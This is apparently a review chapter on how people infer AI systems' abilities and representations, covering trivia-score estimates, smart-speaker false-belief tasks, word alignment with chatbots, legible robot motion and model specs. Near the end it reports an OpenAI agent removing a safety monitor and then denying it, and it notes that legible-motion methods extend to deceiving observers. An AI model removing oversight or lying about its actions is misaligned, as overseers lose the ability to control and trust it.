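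1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *d*)))

A pupil with an ability of 1 therefore correctly answers 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0 and 27% of questions with a difficulty of 2. Kelly and colleagues applied the method to beliefs. They used participants' guesses about someone else's scores to work out which abilities and difficulties the participants seemed to have in mind.

In January 2023, 203 people each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an "AI system" or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. The AI's answers came from language models of the time, which the researchers had matched to the human scores on each topic.

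Participants who never saw the true scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 on average, and the AI to beat them by 3. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. By the end, they still estimated an accurate AI's score at about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person's.

Participants also learned something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A version of the theory with a separate ability for each topic predicted their later estimates slightly better than a version with one general ability. But they expected the AI's abilities across topics to be much more closely related than a person's, when the true scores were about equally related in both cases. After one round with the less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating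 it on mathematics and video games.

The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic, so the "AI system" could be a composite of several programs. Participants may have been quite reasonable to expect one program's abilities to be more closely related than these were. They also had some reason to be cautious, since they had seen the AI's scores on only 36 questions about a topic before their last estimate for it. That is a weaker defence, because people who judged a human had seen just as many and separated the topics more.

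Participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected another person to do badly on it too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. This suggests that they projected difficulty onto the AI less than Dreyfuss and Raux found people did with ChatGPT and mathematics, but not that they had a better idea of how the AI worked. Someone can know that an AI will get five of the next twelve mathematics questions right without knowing which five.

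### Revising a picture without correcting it

In Hilpert and colleagues' study, the people who watched machines learn revised their views of what the machines knew and judged the machines' progress fairly accurately. Their comments fell into four themes. The nine people who watched a program cross the ice made 50 comments about how it made decisions, 36 about its knowledge, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned.

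The same themes covered the 816 written answers from the 34 people who watched the cleaning robot and the robot that pushed a box of medicine. Both robots learned from rewards by trial and error but used different algorithms, so the themes do not depend on one kind of program. Participants rated all four themes as relevant to what they saw, and their ratings rose as the videos went on.

Some participants misidentified the robots' tasks. One wrote that the second robot wanted to "safely place" the medicine for the patient, but its reward depended only on how close the box was to the target, with a large bonus for delivery. Others thought early on that a robot was trying to map its surroundings, which earned it no reward. The story about a patient who needed medicine may have influenced participants more than the description of the rewards did.

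Observers also credited the robots with reasoning. One said the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and learned where the obstacles were in each. But nothing in that robot's table of values corresponded to a quadrant. So a person can track a machine's performance closely and become more confident in a wrong account of its representation.

### Two speakers that share one memory

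Unlike people, some AI systems can draw on the same stored information, so one smart speaker in a home can use what someone has told another. In *Theory of AI Mind*, Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) adapted the false-belief task to test whether people expect this.

In their videos, a man called Scotty tells a smart speaker in his office that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus", then tells another speaker in the dining room that it is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first speaker to play his favourite song. Other participants watched the same scenes with two women in place of the speakers.

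Most of the 57 adults expected the woman in the office to play the song Scotty had named to her, but the speaker to play the one he had named in the dining room. The 131 children, aged three to eight, showed no clear difference. By about five, they expected the speakers to keep separate beliefs, as people do.

The adults were clearly not projecting, since a person in the office would not know what Scotty had said elsewhere. They may have reasoned that both speakers use one account, or they may have used a rule such as "it plays whatever you asked for last". The speakers had the same voice, while the women looked different, which could have encouraged participants to treat the speakers as one character. A question about something that stays in a single device, such as the volume, would help separate these possibilities. Someone who has a shared account in mind should expect the favourite song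 to carry over, but not the volume.

It isn't clear that using such devices taught the adults this. Those with two or more speakers at home showed no detectable difference in their answers from the rest, but there were only 13 of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that adults may have learned about connected devices at work or from general information. Among the oldest children, answers began to diverge between those with and without connected speakers at home, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

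### Adopting a computer's words

In conversation, people's choice of words can reveal what they think their partner understands. Someone who normally says "couch" may start to say "sofa" because their partner does, which psychologists call lexical alignment. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) discusses several possible causes. Hearing a word makes it come to mind more easily, an effect called priming that requires no belief about the partner. People may also repeat a partner's word to be polite, or because they are sure the partner will understand it.

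To find out whether beliefs matter, the researchers varied only whether participants thought their partner was a person or a computer. Participants played a picture-naming game by typing to an unseen partner, which was always a program that sent the same scripted replies. In one experiment, participants first named an object twice with their usual word, such as "bench", and saw each time that their partner had picked the right picture. The partner then called it a "seat". When participants next named the object, they switched to the partner's word 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer, and 15% of the time if they thought it was a person.

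Priming should work equally well with a person and with a computer, and people have no reason to be more polite to the computer. Branigan and colleagues therefore conclude that participants wanted to make sure the computer understood them.

In another experiment, all participants believed that their partner was a computer, but they saw one of two start-up screens. One said "Basic version", with a copyright date of 1987 and a magazine review that praised the low price. The other advertised an advanced, professional edition with an impressive range of features. Participants adopted more of the basic version's words, although both versions behaved identically and made no mistakes. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which people adopted more words from computers than from human partners, and more from computers that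 seemed less capable. The pattern held in typed and spoken conversation.

Experience did little to weaken these beliefs. Participants had twice seen the computer understand "bench", yet they usually stopped using the word. People seem to learn more readily about other people. In *Lexical alignment to non-native speakers*, Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues found that native speakers of British English aligned more with non-native than with native partners, but only when they could not see whether the partner had picked the right picture.

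Branigan and colleagues suggest that people know roughly how someone acquires a language, so they can tell from a few words which other words a foreign speaker is likely to know. A computer might have a large financial vocabulary and lack common nouns, so people can't predict much from its success with one word. This would justify caution about new words, but it doesn't explain why participants abandoned a word the computer had already understood. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues' participants assumed nearly the opposite, expecting an AI that did well on one topic to do well on the others.

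People do adapt to computers in other ways. Branigan and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Susan Brennan in which people at first typed shorter messages to a supposed computer than to a supposed person. By the second half of the conversation, message length depended only on whether the partner wrote long or short replies.

Beliefs also seem to matter less in some spoken conversations. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes experiments in which people aligned as much with computer partners as with human ones. They also aligned as much with a robotic voice as with a more humanlike one, although people in an earlier test had rated the robotic voice as less competent. In *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?*, Cowan and Branigan (2015) found that speakers had a very strong tendency to adopt their partner's words, one that beliefs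 may do little to increase.

### Talking to language models

A chatbot built on a language model rarely fails to understand an ordinary word, so its users see much evidence that it does not need their help. *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes two possible consequences. If people adopt a computer's words because they doubt its competence, they should do so less with a fluent model. If they do so because they respond to computers socially, the habit could remain strong.

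Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each type of word, the measure of alignment is

P(reply contains it | previous message contains it) − P(reply contains it)

For example, if 40% of a user's replies contain a negative word such as "not", but 50% do when ChatGPT has just used one, the score is 0.10. On common nouns, English-speaking users scored 0.141, compared with 0.132 for people talking to each other in everyday conversations and about 0.104 for people in technical support chats with each other. On function words, such as articles and pronouns, users scored 0.035, also within the range for people talking to each other. ChatGPT aligned with its users much more than they aligned with it, scoring 0.442 on nouns and 0.068 on function words.

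Blevins concludes that people align with language models much as they do with one another, and suggests that fluent language triggers the same unconscious process whether a person or a machine produces it. If so, the extra alignment with computers has disappeared. But the comparison is less direct than in the picture-naming experiments, because the people in these conversations were doing different things.

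The measure also limits how high scores for function words can be. If 95% of ChatGPT's messages contain an article, a user's score for articles cannot exceed 0.05, however closely they follow its wording. ChatGPT's messages are long, with about 430 tokens (words or parts of words) in an average exchange, compared with 28 in the everyday conversations. Users may therefore align with ChatGPT more than their scores suggest. The scores for nouns are better evidence, since any given noun is absent from most messages. However, two partners can also use the same nouns because they share a topic.

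If people gradually learned that ChatGPT understood them, their alignment might change over a conversation, but Blevins found no consistent change from turn to turn. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of English conversations with GPT-4o, found that users' personal pronouns became more like the model's over time, but Blevins notes that this did not extend to the study's other measures. A change limited to pronouns fits a social response better than a growing understanding of what the model knows.

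Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, studied a harder case, in which partners had no ready-made words for what they had to describe. The partners took turns describing tangrams, abstract figures made of triangles and other shapes, for the other to pick out from a grid of ten. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks, and both partners saw after every turn whether the choice was right. The 109 participants did not know whether their partner was a person or GPT-5.

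| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct in last block | Words per description in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | About 99% | 56 |

Pairs of people usually settled on a short comparison, such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 nearly always described the shapes and their positions in detail, and then reused much of the same wording. In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt.

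A second experiment tested whether this difference in style was the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, its partners did slightly better, and 59% of them took it for a person. But mixed pairs still made more mistakes and shared less of their wording than pairs of people did. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can agree on what to call them.

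The mixed pairs improved with experience, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from people learning about GPT-5. People wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, so they adapted to it in some way. GPT-5 was partly responsible for the poor results in the first experiment, where it was not detectably more likely to reuse wording that its human partner had understood than wording that had led to a mistake. With the new instructions it did reuse successful wording, but the gap remained.

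### A model of the machine or a habit that works

*What should I say?* (Adkins, 2024) reports a survey of 101 people in which 68 of the 89 who answered the question agreed that they change their phrasing to help an AI understand them. Adkins sees this as a sign that people instinctively try to form a theory of mind for AI. But someone may use short sentences with a voice assistant only because long ones have failed, without any idea why they failed.

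People can use the same word as a partner without having the same concept. Branigan and colleagues cite research by Garrod and Clark in which children playing a game together both said "square" but meant different things by it. A person and a chatbot could do the same for a long time if they never encounter a case where their meanings differ.

There is better evidence that people track what a human partner means. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe an experiment with words such as "bonnet", which usually means part of a car to British speakers and a hat to Americans. British listeners heard these words in a neutral accent, mixed with other words in a British or American accent. They thought of the American meaning more often when the other words sounded American, so they were using a belief about the speaker as well as the sound of the word.

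In Wu and Cai's theory, a person's model of a partner includes what the partner is likely to mean, how reliably words convey meaning to and from the partner, and how much the partner knows. Someone may repeat a computer's word because they have a low opinion of its reliability or knowledge, without having any view of which things the computer would call a "seat".

The tangram game could provide a more direct test. After 50 rounds with GPT-5, participants would see three new figures and predict which two it was most likely to confuse. Two would look like dancers but consist of quite different shapes. The third would look like a bird but share most of its shapes with one of the dancers. People who project would expect GPT-5 to confuse the dancers. Those who have concluded that it encodes the figures as arrangements of shapes would choose the bird and the dancer with similar shapes, and those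 who have learned only that it helps to mention triangles would have to guess. The researchers would then need to check which figures GPT-5 does confuse, because it can describe the same figure as a dancer or as a set of triangles, depending on its instructions.

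## Designing actions that observers can interpret

The people who described tangrams to GPT-5 had to work out what it would understand. Designers can take over some of this work by making a machine choose actions that are easier for an observer to interpret. Most research on this concerns robots that move towards a goal while someone watches.

### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write diaries in their usual scrawl,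 as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page.

Both definitions use a cost function, C, which describes what the observer thinks an efficient robot would avoid. The simplest choice is the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and any path ξ has the score

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

For legibility, the robot's software also needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Dragan and colleagues use a form of inverse planning. After the robot has moved from its start, S, to a point Q, the probability of each goal G is

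P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−C[path from S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the cost of the best path from Q to G. The fraction therefore measures how much of a detour the robot has made if G is its goal. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the total time, so that the early part of the movement counts most.

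Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of two cups that stand 20 cm apart, midway between them, and reaches for the right-hand cup. It can go straight there, or first swing out to a point 15 cm to the right and 20 cm forward. Let the cost be the length of the path in units of 10 cm, and let the observer start with a probability of 0.5 for each cup. Averaging over three moments gives these results:

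| | Direct reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Length of path | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |
| Predictability score | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Probability of right-hand cup after a quarter of the time | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| After half the time | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| After three quarters of the time | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Legibility score | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The swing makes the reach less predictable and more legible. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same reason, but here the exaggeration follows from the mathematics. When the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, though, the most legible path is the direct one, because a swing to either side would suggest a different cup.

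### What observers made of the motion

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the path in the video matched it. Others did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it.

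The direct path matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated path let people identify the goal sooner, averaging 6.75 on a score that rewards early correct answers, compared with 5.73 for the direct path. Random guessing would score 2.5. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation between answers.

People did not find HERB's direct path more predictable than its exaggerated one. The direct path was reportedly more predictable for the dot and the person, although the printed p-value for the person, 0.28, would not support this and is probably a misprint. To find out why HERB differed, the researchers asked five more people how they expected it to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another thought it would be more careful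 than a person, and a third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

These people knew HERB's goal but still disagreed about what it would do, because they had different ideas about its body and how cautious it would be. A single cost function cannot match all their expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer.

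A robot that maximised only legibility could move very strangely. Under the paper's cost function, which is based on squared speed, the legibility score for two objects keeps rising as the path swings further from the wrong one. The researchers therefore limited the cost of the path to a value, β, and tested seven limits with a moving dot and 297 participants. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. Another 90 people watched only the first half of a path. Those who saw the path for β = 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path for β = 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object, a possibility the formula leaves out.

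These were mostly short videos, but Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion also helped people perform better on a physical task with a robot and increased their trust and comfort.

### Inverse inverse planning

The same approach can convey more than which object a robot wants. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) choose a conclusion they want an observer to reach, then search for actions that would lead the observer to it. They call this "inverse inverse planning". A program simulates an observer who uses inverse planning, tries many sequences of actions, and keeps those that have the desired effect on the simulated observer's beliefs.

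In their main example, a cartoon robot and a weak cube of cheese move around a kitchen that has one pink tile and one green tile. The robot may want to help the cheese reach its favourite tile, hinder it, or do neither. To portray a helpful robot, the program looks for a sequence of events, σ, that maximises

Σ_t P(robot is helping | σ up to step t)

A helpful robot that simply acts efficiently can look indifferent. In one animation, the cheese reaches the pink tile by itself, so the robot has no reason to help and goes to stand on the green one. In the program's version, the robot pushes the cheese onto its tile and then steps back.

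Chandra and colleagues showed 98 people the program's animations and ones where the characters just acted efficiently. When the robot was meant to be helping, 73% of viewers recognised this in the program's animations and 6% in the efficient ones. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. For indifference, they were 73% and 75%, since a robot that ignores the cheese already looks indifferent.

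The program also had to allow for observers who give up on finding a goal, as some of the people watching the dot seem to have done. Chandra and colleagues added the possibility that a character is moving at random, and made the program favor actions for which random movement is an improbable explanation.

All of this work used cartoons, and the viewers did not know that a computer had planned the characters' actions. An animation could take a minute or two to produce, even with 44 processors and much of the calculation done in advance. A robot working beside someone would need a much faster method and a simulated observer that considers more than two tiles and a handful of motives.

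Actions planned for an observer can also mislead that observer. In another of Chandra and colleagues' animations, a hopping lamp pulls a light box up a hill while moving as if the box were heavy. Of 35 viewers, 69% judged this box to be heavier than one that weighed five times as much. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception. An observer may therefore find a robot's motion easy to interpret and still interpret it wrongly.

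### Agents trained on a model of human beliefs

In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) trained AI agents to account for what their human partners would infer. In their example, a person and an AI agent need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, but cannot talk to each other. The person is close to the hydrant. An agent that expects the person to go to the hydrant whatever it does will take the long route to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the agent can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them.

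In the experiments, a person and an agent moved around an eight-by-eight grid. Each could reach one of two goals, and they earned points only if they reached goals of the same type, such as two stars. To model how people move, Yu and colleagues first had 190 people play 30 games each with an AI partner and told them which goal to reach. They then trained a neural network on about 136,000 of these people's decisions to predict their next move. It correctly predicted 79% of moves by people whose data it was not trained on, compared with 45% for a model in which people take the shortest path.

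They then built the model of human beliefs on top of this network:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(move | position, goal)

The symbol Π means the product of the probabilities of all the moves. Each probability comes from the network, which learned from people. The model therefore assumes that an observer expects the AI to move as a person would, which is a form of projection.

The belief model predicted individual observers' guesses poorly. In a simpler version of the task, 200 people watched an agent move and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. They were right 59% of the time. The belief model matched their guesses 58% of the time, while a version that assumed observers expect the shortest path matched them 50% of the time, no better than chance. Much of the mismatch arose because people's guesses were very inconsistent.

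Even so, the belief model was useful for training. Yu and colleagues gave some agents a bonus for moves that would lead the model to infer the right goal. They showed 300 people four to eight moves by one of four kinds of agent. People identified the goals of agents trained without the bonus 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. They did significantly better with agents trained with the bonus, and best when that training used the model based on how people really move.

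In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five kinds of agent. Pairs scored highest when the agent's training included the belief model, significantly higher than when the agent had learned how people move but not what they infer (p < 0.0001). In one layout, the agent with the belief model began by moving up, towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners also went to a star. An agent trained only by playing with itself moved down, which did not reveal its goal, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at a matching goal. In another layout, most agents waited for the person to commit first, and the belief model made no difference.

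Signalling a goal can lower the score if the partner doesn't use the signal. In simulations, the belief model raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.77 when partners inferred the agent's goal, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.58 when they did not. The human results therefore suggest that many participants responded to what the agent's moves revealed, though some may not have thought about its goal. Over 30 games with the same agent, a participant could learn that it usually ends up on the side it first moves towards.

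### Showing what a machine has noticed

In Yu and colleagues' game, both players saw the same squares and stars. The other methods also use a single description of the scene to plan the machine's actions and simulate the observer. They can show which goal a machine is pursuing, but they go wrong if the machine represents the scene differently from the person watching.

Suppose the robot is now reaching for the left-hand cup, but its camera has registered a reflection as an object. To avoid the reflection, the hand swings 15 cm to the right. Halfway through the movement, an observer who sees a clear table will assign a probability of 0.76 to the right-hand cup being the target. The robot might have planned the most legible path around the obstacle in its map, but that path misleads anyone who doesn't see an obstacle there.

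In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa relax a related assumption of earlier methods, that the observer can see everything about the robot's motion. A real person watches from one place. Accounting for this changes which movements look clear to that person, but it does not tell them about the reflection.

A designer could reveal what a machine has noticed by applying inverse inverse planning to its representation instead of its goal. The machine would then choose an action from which an observer is likely to infer its actual representation.

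The delivery robot could do this at the pillar's shadow. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.2 to the robot having registered the shadow as an obstacle, 0.5 to a rule that makes it wait there, and 0.3 to a breakdown. The robot would stop in all three cases, so stopping tells the observer nothing. But suppose it then creeps along the edge of the shadow, following its outline. The observer might think it would do this half the time if it had registered an obstacle, and only 2% of the time otherwise. The probability that it has registered an obstacle then rises to

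0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.86

The observer now has good reason to switch on a lamp instead of calling a technician. They still can't tell whether the robot is mistaking the shadow for a box or a hole, because the robot would avoid the edge of either.

The lamp and its box are some evidence that this could work, because viewers inferred something about an object from the way a character moved. But the manoeuvre would not persuade an observer who had already ruled out the right explanation. It also takes time, so the robot should save it for situations that would puzzle people, which software with no category for shadows can't easily identify. A robot also can't trace the outline of something it hasn't detected. If it has missed a glass door, its movements won't reveal this until it is too late.

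### Displays of what a machine detects

A display can reveal such an omission because an observer can see that the door is missing from it. It also gives people the information when they need it, unlike the written descriptions of a robot's senses that Thellman and Ziemke's participants did not always manage to apply. Wang and colleagues' students were much more accurate in judging what Pepper could see once augmented reality marked the limits of its view, so people can use information about a machine's perception when it appears in the scene.

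A display should address what the observer is likely to get wrong. When the delivery robot stops at a shadow, an outline around the shadow would show that the robot had registered something there, and the label "obstacle" would show how it had categorised it. Marking the robot's field of view on the floor would not explain the stop, because the shadow is plainly in view. But *NavSight in the Wild*, in which handrails puzzled a user, suggests that seeing a machine's category does not always help a person predict where the machine will apply it next.

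Displays may also make people trust a machine too much. The drivers in Mersinger's survey generally expected a car to respond appropriately to whatever they thought it could detect, so a driver who sees a cyclist outlined on the dashboard display may believe the car will slow down.

Suppose a car outlines 98 of every 100 cyclists on its display and brakes properly for 95 of those 98. A driver who takes over only when there is no outline will step in for the two cyclists the car missed, but not for the three it detected and didn't brake properly for. The driver relies too much on the display even though it accurately shows what the car has detected. The students' scores with Pepper don't measure this risk, because the students only had to judge what was in view. An experiment on over-trust would have to include cases in which the machine detects something but responds badly, and record whether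 people step in.

### Published rules as an aid to prediction

Although a language model has no path for an observer to watch, the company that builds it can publish a description of how it should behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists predictability as one of the Spec's purposes. The Spec contains a fairly small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and users and developers can override only the defaults. According to OpenAI, the defaults let people anticipate what a model will do without writing detailed instructions, and explicit policies make it handle similar requests more consistently.

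Such a document could correct observers who project their own views onto the model. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Someone who disapproves of smoking might expect the model to raise ethical objections first. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and raising those objections is a violation.

But a reader who knows a rule still has to predict how the model will categorise a request. The Spec rules out help with making a bomb, but a teacher who asks about a loud chemistry demonstration can't tell from this rule alone whether the model will treat the question as one about teaching or explosives. Similarly, someone who knows that the delivery robot stops at obstacles can't tell from this whether it will treat a shadow as an obstacle.

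OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version is organised around five values, drops much of the detailed guidance on style, and explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Using this history may make a model more useful to each person but harder for anyone else to predict, because two people could type the same request and get different answers for reasons that neither can see in the other's conversation.

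The change is one of degree. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, which fails people in situations they did not foresee, and against privately deciding what they "really" want, which replaces their judgment with the model's. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but should leave the decision to them. A reader can predict from this that the model won't secretly hold the email back, but it is harder to predict whether the model will comment on a particular email.

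Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases, where readers most need help with prediction. In March, OpenAI had argued that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable, although it added that explicit rules would never capture everything that matters.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on rules. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles of action and the constitution as a document about character and virtue. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents it as an account of the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, which Anthropic also uses in training. Someone who understands those reasons might be able to predict what Claude will do in a situation that no rule mentions. But they would have to decide what a word like "honest"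 or "caring" implies there, and could easily supply their own meaning. Rules leave less room for this in the cases they cover, and give less guidance in the rest. (Making people and machines agree on such categories is a separate problem.)

Some rules make it less important to know how a model represents its situation. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. If a model reliably followed this rule, people could predict its caution without determining what it believed, a question Anthropic's investigators tried to answer about Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action can be just as real.

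Models do not follow these documents reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and partly because training can have unintended results. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Constantin reports that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A reader who relied on the Spec's commitment to honesty would have expected the agent to admit it.

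OpenAI has published tests of whether its models behave as the Spec describes, but these don't measure how well people who have read the Spec can predict the models' behavior. To measure that, researchers could give the relevant passages to one of two groups, then ask both groups to predict a model's replies. Requests like the tobacco plan would show whether readers had learned the rules. Borderline requests, like the teacher's question about a chemistry demonstration, would show whether they could also tell which rule the model would apply.

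## Aligning human and machine categories

Someone who knows every rule in a model's published specification can still mispredict the model by misjudging how it will categorise a request. Developers could reduce this problem by making the machine's categories more like people's, so that people who project their own categories onto it are usually right, or people could learn the machine's categories. For example, the delivery robot's makers could train its software to tell shadows from obstacles, or the office staff could learn that it treats any dark patch as an obstacle.

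### Measuring the mismatch

Cognitive scientists have long studied how people represent things by having them judge how similar pairs of things are, and the same approach works for machines. For example, people might rate the similarity of each pair of pictures from a set showing a lizard, a dog and a leaf, using a scale from 0 to 10. An image network turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers can measure how similar the network's representations of two pictures are by multiplying the matching numbers in their vectors and adding up the results.

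Real vectors are much longer, and most of their numbers have no obvious meaning. This example uses only two numbers, the first high for animals and the second high for green, textured surfaces. The lizard is (2, 3), the dog is (3, 0) and the leaf is (0, 3).

| Pair | People's rating | Network's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 6 | 2 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 6 |
| Lizard and leaf | 2 | 2 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 |
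| Dog and leaf | 1 | 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 |

A method called representational similarity analysis compares the order of the pairs. People put the lizard and dog first and the lizard and leaf second, while the network does the opposite. If *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5

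A correlation of 1 would mean that people and the network ranked the pairs in the same order, and −1 that they ranked them in opposite orders.

In the odd-one-out task, a person or a network picks the picture that differs most from the other two. Given a dog, a lizard and a leaf, people would pick the leaf, but the network would pick the dog, because the lizard and the leaf are its most similar pair. Real networks make this kind of choice. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that one widely used classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

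Researchers who can't see inside a model can ask it for ratings instead. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had language models rate how closely related pairs of words were, using 67 words that people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings were closest to people's, but no model matched any individual's ratings more than moderately well. These models are now old, but the result illustrates why a model that resembles people on average can still surprise someone who assumes it shares their own categories.

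Even a perfect correlation would not prove that a machine uses human categories. A network that grouped things by whether they had four legs would agree with people about the lizard, the dog and the leaf, but would also group a table with the animals. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Concept Alignment* that similar representations do not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

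### The argument for shared concepts

*Concept Alignment* argues that AI systems need to share people's concepts before they can share people's values. In one of its examples, children who do not yet understand volume think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about whether they had done so.

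A shared word can hide this kind of difference. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" when there was snow in the background. Someone who saw it label a series of wolves correctly would expect it to recognise a wolf on a beach, and would probably be wrong. They also attribute a pedestrian's death, caused by a self-driving Uber, to the system having no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crossing.

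Fluent language does not prove that a chatbot means what its users mean, either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "a moment in a rabbit's life", and all three fit every time the speaker points at a rabbit. Rane and colleagues suggest that machines, like people, should connect words to sights, sounds and other experience, and refine their concepts in conversation. They want people to be able to talk to an AI system as effectively as they talk to each other, with fewer of the "weird" mistakes that no person would make.

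The juice example shows that shared values are not enough, but it doesn't show that concepts have to come first. In the maze experiment, the algorithm that correctly identified the traveller's goal did so by inferring the goal and the traveller's understanding of the maze together. A machine might also learn people's concepts and values together.

### Training vision models on human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a method called AligNet for making a vision model's categories more like people's. They used people's odd-one-out judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects to find a linear transformation of a large network's vectors that made its choices match people's more closely. In the lizard example, halving the second number in each vector would be enough, because the similarity of the lizard and the dog would stay at 6, while that of the lizard and the leaf would fall from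 9 to 2.25.

The researchers also trained the network to reproduce people's uncertainty. If people would choose the leaf about 70% of the time, the network should give it a probability of about 0.7, not 1.

The researchers then used this network as a teacher for other vision models. They sorted ImageNet photographs into broad clusters with it, and repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each set of three, they recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible choice. They trained the other models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for changing too much from their original state. The teacher could supply far more judgments than the researchers could have collected from people.

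To test the results, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The models' agreement with the majority's choice improved most on pictures from very different categories, where guessing would match it a third of the time. On these pictures, agreement rose from 36% to 57% before training to 66% to 69% afterwards, while an individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. Its correlation with how long people took to answer these questions rose from near zero to about 0.5.

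Models trained on odd-one-out judgments got better at making them, as expected, but they also improved at tasks they had not been trained on. When the models had to classify pictures after seeing one example of each category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs that are easier for people than for machines, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

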